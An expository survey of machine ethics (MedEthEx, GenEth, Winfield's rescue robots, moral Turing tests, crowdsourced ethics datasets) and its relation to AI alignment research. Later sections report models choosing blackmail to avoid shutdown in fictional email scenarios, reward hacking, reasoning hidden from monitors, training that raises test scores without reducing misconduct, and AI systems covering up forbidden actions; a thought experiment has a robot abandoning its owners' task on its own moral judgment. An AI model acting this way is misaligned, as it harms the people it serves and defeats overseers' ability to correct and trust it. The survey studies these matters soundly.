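In the third training case, a man denies that he has cancer. Trying again scores 1, 1 and −1 on the three duties, and accepting scores −1, −1 and 1, so trying again minus accepting gives 2, 2 and −2. These differences satisfy the third clause, which requires at least 1, −4 and −2. The first clause fails because it requires an autonomy difference of at least 3, the second also fails on autonomy, and the fourth fails because it requires 3 on beneficence. Accepting minus trying again gives −2, −2 and 2, which satisfies none of the clauses. The worker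 should therefore try again.

Under the principle, the worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and the patient stands either to suffer any harm or to lose a large benefit. The principle gave the right answer in all 14 other cases.

Fixed weights for the duties could not have done this, as the first and third training cases show. Trying again wins the third case only if the weights for harm and benefit add up to more than the weight for autonomy. Accepting wins the first case, where the differences are −4, −4 and 3, only if four times that sum is less than three times the weight for autonomy. Both can be true only if autonomy has a negative weight, which would make respect for the patient count against an action. The patient's autonomy works more like a threshold, because harm and benefit no longer matter once a refusal is fully autonomous.

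The result on the 14 other cases is less impressive than it sounds, because the program had to generalise in only two of them, both involving harm without any loss of benefit. Eight of the other answers follow from the first training case alone, by what Anderson and colleagues call a commonsense inference. That case is the most extreme of its kind, and if a worker should accept an autonomous refusal that will kill the patient, the worker should also accept one that will do less damage. The remaining four answers follow from the other training cases in the same way.

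There was also no independent standard for judging the system's answers. The team took the right answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist, and assumed that other bioethicists would agree. People also had to do the hardest part, looking at a patient and deciding how autonomous the refusal was.

The 18 cases cover a very narrow range of situations. In all of them, the treatment both prevents harm and benefits the patient, so these two considerations never conflict. Suppose instead that one action prevents severe harm while the other brings a large benefit and respects autonomy slightly more, giving differences of 4 for harm, −4 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. The first action is then preferable under the third clause, and the second under the fourth. The team expected to refine the principle as new cases turned up, and this one would certainly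 require a change.

### EthEl and GenEth

The Andersons' next system, EthEl, acted on the same principle that MedEthEx had used only to give advice. It reminded elderly patients to take their medicine and decided when a refusal was serious enough to report to an overseer, usually a doctor. The doctor entered the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur and that good to be lost. EthEl raised the scores for harm and lost benefit as the hours passed. It reminded the patient when the principle favoured reminding over waiting, and contacted the doctor when the patient had ignored reminders and the principle favoured reporting.

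The Andersons considered EthEl a minimal example of an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, and it meets the definition. But they had to treat reporting a patient to a doctor as equivalent to trying again to persuade her. A patient might accept a second conversation but strongly object to being reported, and none of the three duties covers her privacy.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) addressed the problem of missing duties with *GenEth*, a program that starts with no list of duties. An ethicist describes a dilemma, enters cases one at a time and says which features matter in each, and the program infers whether the machine has a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. If two cases look identical but the ethicist gives opposite answers, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale for an existing one.

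The Andersons' example is a car that can take control from its driver. It should not take over when the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, or speeds on the way to a hospital with a passenger. It should take over when the driver weaves between lanes for no reason, greatly exceeds the speed limit without an excuse, or is about to hit a person and hasn't braked. It should also take over when the driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. GenEth produced a five-clause principle from these six cases. The Andersons used the same method for medication reminders, search and rescue, and the original dilemma about refusing treatment.

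GenEth makes it much easier to extend a principle, but the principles still fail in the way that MedEthEx's did. Under one of the five clauses, the action that better keeps the car in its lane is preferable, whatever else is at stake. If a driver swerves round a child, by that clause the system should take control and steer back, while by another clause, about preventing harm, it should leave the driver alone. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything and that more would refine the principle. The argument for explicit principles was that they would handle situations nobody had thought of, but an ethicist still has to think of the child before adding that case.

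### Cases, networks and logic

Bruce McLaren's programs left the ethical decision to the user. Truth-Teller compared two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and listed the reasons that applied to both, or more strongly to one. His second program, SIROCCO, took a new problem in engineering ethics and retrieved the relevant professional codes and past cases. It did this more accurately than most other methods of the time but less well than a human.

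Marcello Guarini tested how well a machine could judge moral cases without being given principles. He trained a small neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable, and it gave plausible answers to many new cases. A second network looked for pairs of similar cases that the first had classified differently, to find the feature that made the difference. Guarini concluded that moral reasoning involves more than learning from cases, because people seem to need principles when they revise their views.

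Other researchers took a fully top-down approach, using formal logic. Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues wanted proofs that a robot would take only permissible actions and perform all obligatory ones, leaving others to specify which actions those were. Thomas Powers considered a machine that would apply Kant's test by turning each proposed rule of action into a universal law and checking whether it contradicted the rules already accepted. If it did, he needed a better reason to keep the older rule than that it came first. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya used what they call prospective logic, in which a program works out the consequences of hypothetical choices before choosing between them.

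### Robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It checks each proposed strike against rules drawn from the laws of war and the military's rules of engagement, and blocks any strike that breaks them. Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that robots could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, so the governor would apply its rules to incorrect information. Arkin tested his ideas in simulation. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had put even limited moral principles into real robots, one by the Andersons and one by Winfield himself.

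Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, experimented with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole in the floor. One robot ran a simulation twice a second to predict what would happen to itself and to a second robot, which stood in for a human and could not detect the hole. If the robot's choice of action made no difference to the "human", it looked after its own safety. Otherwise it chose the action least dangerous for the "human", even at some risk to itself. With one "human", it prevented the fall every time by driving into the other robot's path, which made the other robot turn away. With two, it saved only one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

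The robot had time to save at least one of the two. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) explains that the robot "dithers", starting towards one, detecting the danger to the other and changing course until it is too late to save either. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But almost any rule that made the robot stick to its first choice would have helped, and recognising this required no expertise in ethics. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield says that he could build a robot with consequentialist ethics because a simulation can estimate consequences, and that it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or virtues.

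The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher worked on proving that such machines behave as intended. They used model checking, in which a program examines every possible execution of a system to see whether a stated property always holds. With Winfield, they proved that a robot like his would choose an action it predicted would end with the human in the hole only if it predicted the same outcome for every other action. They also checked an unmanned aircraft that ranks its rules, including rules against hitting people and other aircraft. Such proofs are useful, but their value depends on which property the researchers choose to prove. A robot could satisfy the property about the hole at every step and still save nobody because it kept switching between actions.

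### Where the building stands

Zhong and colleagues found that the field has many prototypes and few shared standards. Among the works they reviewed, about 70% of those that start from rules or consequences are top-down, and about 80% of those that start from datasets or examples are bottom-up. Inductive logic programming, the Andersons' technique, is still the most prominent kind of hybrid. Nearly half of the top-down papers include no evaluation, often because the system was unfinished. Most of the bottom-up papers include one, though it usually tests whether the machine agrees with ordinary people.

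Newer work is mostly about learning. Zhong and colleagues regard case-based programs like McLaren's as outdated, and attention has moved to networks that learn moral judgements from large collections of text. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) covers systems that learn from rewards and punishments, which earlier reviews tended to leave out. This shift has helped virtue ethics, which designers long avoided because nobody could write the virtues down as rules. Zhong and colleagues find that bottom-up attempts at virtue ethics are about as common as top-down ones, though both are rare.

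For sensitive decisions, Zhong and colleagues recommend putting explicit principles first and using data only as a supplement or a last resort. A designer who took that advice today could remove one of MedEthEx's worst limitations, the need for a person to enter scores by hand, by having a language model estimate them from a description of the patient. Anyone could still read the principle, but the answer would often depend on whether the model had scored the patient's refusal as fully autonomous, and it would be hard to find out why it gave that score.

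## Testing moral judgement, and the relation to AI alignment

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered whether a version limited to moral questions could identify an artificial moral agent. A conversational test favours machines that talk well about ethics, whereas people also judge one another by what they do. The judge might therefore read descriptions of what a human and a machine had done, with clues to their identity removed. But a machine could fail this test by behaving noticeably better than the human. In their comparative moral Turing test, the judge says which of the two behaved less morally, and the machine passes if judges do not choose it significantly more often than they choose the human.

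Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4 in 2024. They asked 299 American adults to compare its written moral evaluations with those of people, without revealing which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. When they learned that a computer had written one evaluation in each pair, they could identify the computer's more often than chance, possibly because it was better. GPT-4 therefore did well on the comparative test but failed the ordinary one, much as Allen and his co-authors had foreseen. The study did not test how GPT-4 behaves.

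Allen, Varner and Zinser recognised that their standard might be too low, since a machine can pass by being no worse than an ordinary person. The Andersons therefore replaced ordinary people with ethicists, because they wanted to hold the machine's principle to the highest standard. Their Ethical Turing test gives a machine and ethicists the same dilemmas and counts how often the machine's answers match the ethicists'. The Andersons also liked that this count could show gradual improvement.

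A test of GenEth, a program that extracts principles from ethicists' judgements, put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The questions covered medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and taking control of a car. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 of the questions, and a majority agreed with it on each of the other 11.

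The 88% figure is inflated because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four disagreed with it three, three, four and seven times, so they matched it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Each dilemma offered two actions, so choosing at random would have matched about half the time.

A bigger problem is that the system had trained on 17 of the 28 questions, and GenEth's learning method guarantees that it reproduces its training answers. On those questions, the test only showed whether other ethicists agreed with the answers people had entered, not whether the principle works in new cases. The overall figure would be the same even if all 17 disagreements had been about the 11 new questions, in which case the four outside ethicists would have matched the system on only 27 of their 44 answers to those questions.

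The Andersons expected a better result if they reworded the questions to point more clearly to the relevant ethical features. That might clear up some misunderstandings, but noticing those features is a large part of moral judgement, and the ethicists would no longer have to do it themselves. The ethicists disagreed most about the dilemma over refusing treatment. This is awkward because the Andersons had started with medicine, believing that ethicists agreed more there than elsewhere. They replied that nobody was likely to let a machine act alone in such a sensitive matter.

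### Experts or the public

At the 2005 symposium, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University had proposed a very different standard, based on what people in general think and feel about an action. A household robot would gather statistics on this from the web, without the involvement of ethicists, and use them as a safety check.

In the Moral Machine survey, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing somebody. They made almost 40 million decisions. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. An ethics commission appointed by the German government had said in 2017 that cars must not choose between victims by age, so a car that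 followed the survey's preference for the young would break the commission's rule.

Other researchers collected public judgements for machines to learn from. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and common sense. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports that Hendrycks's team hired English-speaking crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and discarded scenarios on which too few of them agreed. The Andersons likewise kept machines away from dilemmas that divide ethicists. Excluding disputed cases is a reasonable precaution, but it means that a high score shows little about how a machine would handle them.

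Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on everyday situations. Delphi's makers presented the collection as a record of what the participants thought, not as a standard to follow. They also appealed to the philosopher John Rawls. According to Vishwanath and Slavkovik's *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), Lamberti and colleagues complained that Delphi's makers claimed to rely on Rawls's theory but left out its conception of justice.

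People's judgements also depend on what they are asked to judge. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) told 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard, which would kill one other miner if diverted. When a repairman stood at the switch, 71.1% thought it was permissible for him to divert the train, and the same percentage said so of a robot. When Chen and Xie mentioned that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the figure fell to 61.8%. Asked about the engineers instead, 62.9% thought it was permissible for them to program the robot to divert the train.

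Some of these differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, so their size is uncertain. But the robot does the same thing in all three versions. Anyone who wants to base a robot's behaviour on public opinion has to choose which version to ask people about, and they can't settle that choice with a survey.

It seems sensible to let ethicists decide how a machine with one job in a hospital should behave, because they can draw on professional codes and a long record of past cases. Letting five ethicists decide how a chatbot advises millions of people about their families is much harder to justify.

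### Language models' judgement and conduct

Language models pick up a good deal of public opinion from ordinary text. Alizadeh and colleagues tested how much moral judgement four open models had before being trained as assistants. All four were far weaker than the best systems of 2026. Each model labelled moral claims as true or false without seeing any human answers. An algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization started with a few random labels and repeatedly revised them to make the set logically consistent and each label easy for the model to predict from the others.

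Alizadeh and colleagues used 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, including one that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. For every model, the final labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time, which was better than the chat version of the same model did when asked directly. A small model from the French company Mistral improved from 67% to 96% on commonsense questions from ETHICS, but only from 49% to 60% on the utilitarian questions. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but their sample question is which of two afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant, on which reasonable people could disagree.

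These results make Rzepka and Araki's idea look better than it did in 2005, since ordinary text evidently contains a usable record of what people think is right. But a consistent prejudice is also coherent, so Alizadeh and colleagues checked for prejudice with 8,094 statements about the human rights of different groups. The untrained models failed to affirm the right in about 12% of cases and the chat models in about 10%, while the algorithm's labels failed in 4.1%. Some of these failures may not be prejudice. The models did much better on statements that poor people *should* have a right than on statements that they have it, and rejecting the latter may just reflect how the world is.

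Tests like these score only the verdict. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) object that a model can reach the right verdict through a chance correlation in its training data, which makes it unreliable in new situations. In their test, a model has to work out what an abstract value such as loyalty requires in a particular case, then check the likely consequences of each action against that requirement. The open models they tried varied a lot and had particular trouble with abductive reasoning (inferring the most plausible explanation). This approach seems consistent with the Andersons' view that a machine must be able to justify its decisions, although their own test counted only matching answers.

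Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, thinks it is a mistake to demand a language model's real reasons, because the model may construct its explanation after deciding. Brophy would judge a model by whether it reliably behaves as a moral person would, accepts correction and gives reasons that people find satisfactory. This standard is practical but requires tests of behaviour, and most of the tests above collect only the model's opinions.

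Anthropic has tested its Claude models by giving them tasks to carry out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses fictional scenarios in which a model works with a company's email. In one, an employee called Kyle is about to shut the model down, and the emails reveal that he is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often recognised that it was blackmail. One described the use of the affair as an "ethical gray area" that might count as blackmail, then went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal.

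That model had identified the morally relevant fact, which is most of what a test of judgement measures, but this did not change what it did. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though no ethical theory treats an agent's name as morally relevant. A good score on moral questions therefore shows that a model can tell right from wrong in the cases tested, but is weak evidence of how it will act when it has a goal and the means to pursue it.

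Another way to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes down as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that one recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

### Two fields with one problem

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend or in accordance with human values. Alignment researchers often cite Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Machine ethicists could have worked on this problem in 2005, and at least one person told them to.

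Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted a paper to the symposium. The organisers rejected it but invited him to present a poster. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that every paper about implementation except Marcello Guarini's, on neural networks, relied on logic. He overlooked Rzepka and Araki. Hibbard thought that intelligence was essentially reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it rewards. Such a system builds its own model of the world from experience. He expected that model to override any ethics its designers had written in as logic, so he thought the ethics had to go into the rewards.

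Hibbard's rejected paper, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), proposed rewarding machines for the long-term happiness of all humans, with priority for the least happy, and settling the details through democratic politics. Critics had told Hibbard that such a machine might fill the world with smiling dolls. He called this absurd, because a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than people do. But even a machine that could distinguish dolls from happy people could still make dolls if its reward counted smiles. Alignment researchers call this reward hacking. Hibbard was right about the importance of reinforcement learning, which companies now use in training chatbots, but he was too confident that intelligence would prevent reward hacking.

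In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, of the Singularity Institute, raised a similar worry about moral theories. They imagined an extremely powerful machine that does exactly what its designers specify. A machine told to maximise pleasure might turn everything, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure from the least material. One told to minimise suffering might painlessly kill everyone. One given a list of rules would find some terrible outcome that the rules did not forbid. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that giving such a machine any existing moral theory would produce results almost nobody wants, and they suggested studying what people would value after fuller reflection.

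Their argument depends on the machine being very powerful and very literal. MedEthEx could only recommend one of two actions, so a flaw in its principle could do little damage. But GenEth's lane-keeping clause has the same fault on a small scale, because it ignores everything else at stake.

Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, supposes that philosophers find the correct moral theory, everybody accepts it and every machine follows it. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, and it never returns. Under this theory, a machine should help the people in greatest need, so the robot has gone to build wells. One could reply that the robot is right and the Joneses should do their own shopping. Baum leaves open whether morality should override everything else, but the story shows that acting morally and doing what the user wants are different aims. The robot could satisfy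 a machine ethicist but not an alignment researcher who wanted machines to do as people intend.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in 2020 that because people hold different but reasonable beliefs about value, designers should look for principles they can all accept rather than for the true moral theory. Designers might look for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights. They might also ask what people would choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society, or use a democratic procedure.

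Vishwanath and Slavkovik think machine ethics and AI alignment broadly differ in where they get their standards. Machine ethicists take theirs from moral philosophy and try to build an agent that can recognise what matters morally in a situation. Alignment researchers more often draw on political philosophy, social choice theory and human feedback. Many of them were also drawn to the subject by worry about the harm AI might do, while machine ethicists tended to hope it could do good. Vishwanath and Slavkovik conclude that neither field is closer than the other to securing ethical behaviour. Machine ethicists lack an agreed theory, and alignment researchers have to decide whose values to include and how often to update them.

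Vishwanath and Slavkovik also describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and their choices determine its rewards, as a way of collecting an overlapping consensus. That description is generous, because the people comparing answers are usually hired to do so, and preferring one answer to another isn't the same as agreeing to a principle.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a stronger objection to relying on feedback. They distinguish moral aggregation, which weighs different values against each other, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. Machine ethicists typically do the first and alignment researchers the second. Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's views still requires weighing values, but moves the weighing somewhere else, "often opaquely".

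Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer a chatbot's answer that respects a patient's refusal of treatment. Each of them has weighed the patient's autonomy against the harm, but nobody has recorded how. Somebody at the company has also decided whom to ask and how to treat the other 40. MedEthEx used a crude table to weigh the same duties, but anyone could read and criticise it. Baum and Slavkovik are right that using feedback requires the same moral choices but leaves less of a record of them.

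### A constitution as a hybrid approach

*Claude’s Constitution* describes in ordinary prose the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on Claude's character and aims to keep the rest of Claude's training consistent with it. In *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic accepts that no document can anticipate every value that will come up in millions of conversations, and says it wants Claude to apply good judgement in context.

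This looks like a hybrid of the top-down and bottom-up approaches, since people write the principles and a network learns from material based on them. The Andersons' MedEthEx, also a hybrid, applied its principle directly, so a user could see which clause had decided a case. No program applies Claude's constitution in that way, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the approach works.

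Kutasov and colleagues ran several experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled their tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. In every example the assistant resisted the temptation. This training lowered the model's rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the assistant also explained its decision in terms of ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant made the right decision in both sets, so the explanations probably caused the larger drop.

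They then tried training on examples much less like the tests. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of this (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training directly on the test-like examples had improved the test scores without reducing misconduct in separate audits, so a developer who relied on it could easily have thought a model safer than it was.

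The constitution seems to have mattered a good deal. Claude wrote the advice and then revised each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this revision, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

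This is encouraging for the Andersons' view that a machine needs reasons as well as right answers, but it doesn't show that the trained model acts because of the reasons it gives. The explanations in the training data were the ones an assistant would show its user, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, returned to the old question of which moral theory to build into machines. They wrote four constitutions, based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics and obedience to humans, and trained a small model on examples revised to fit each one. Even when the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts, the models became safer in other areas. The models also tended to endorse the theory behind their constitution.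 The theories differed in how well their effects carried over to unfamiliar cases, and the theory that did best on familiar cases did not always carry over best. This gives designers a practical reason to compare theories, though it is not evidence about which theory is true.

Other results are less hopeful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about AI behaviour before the later stages of training. On realistic chat and agent tests, the model scored about the same whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer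 systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

Lindsey's remark is a general judgement without figures, but it is probably the better guide to current models. Kutasov and colleagues worked with models from 2025 and relied heavily on three kinds of fictional scenario. Their results also partly fit Lindsey's remark, since the most obvious kind of training generalised poorly. Training a model on ethical advice still seems more promising than training it on cases that resemble the test, but a developer would need to check this on newer models doing real work.
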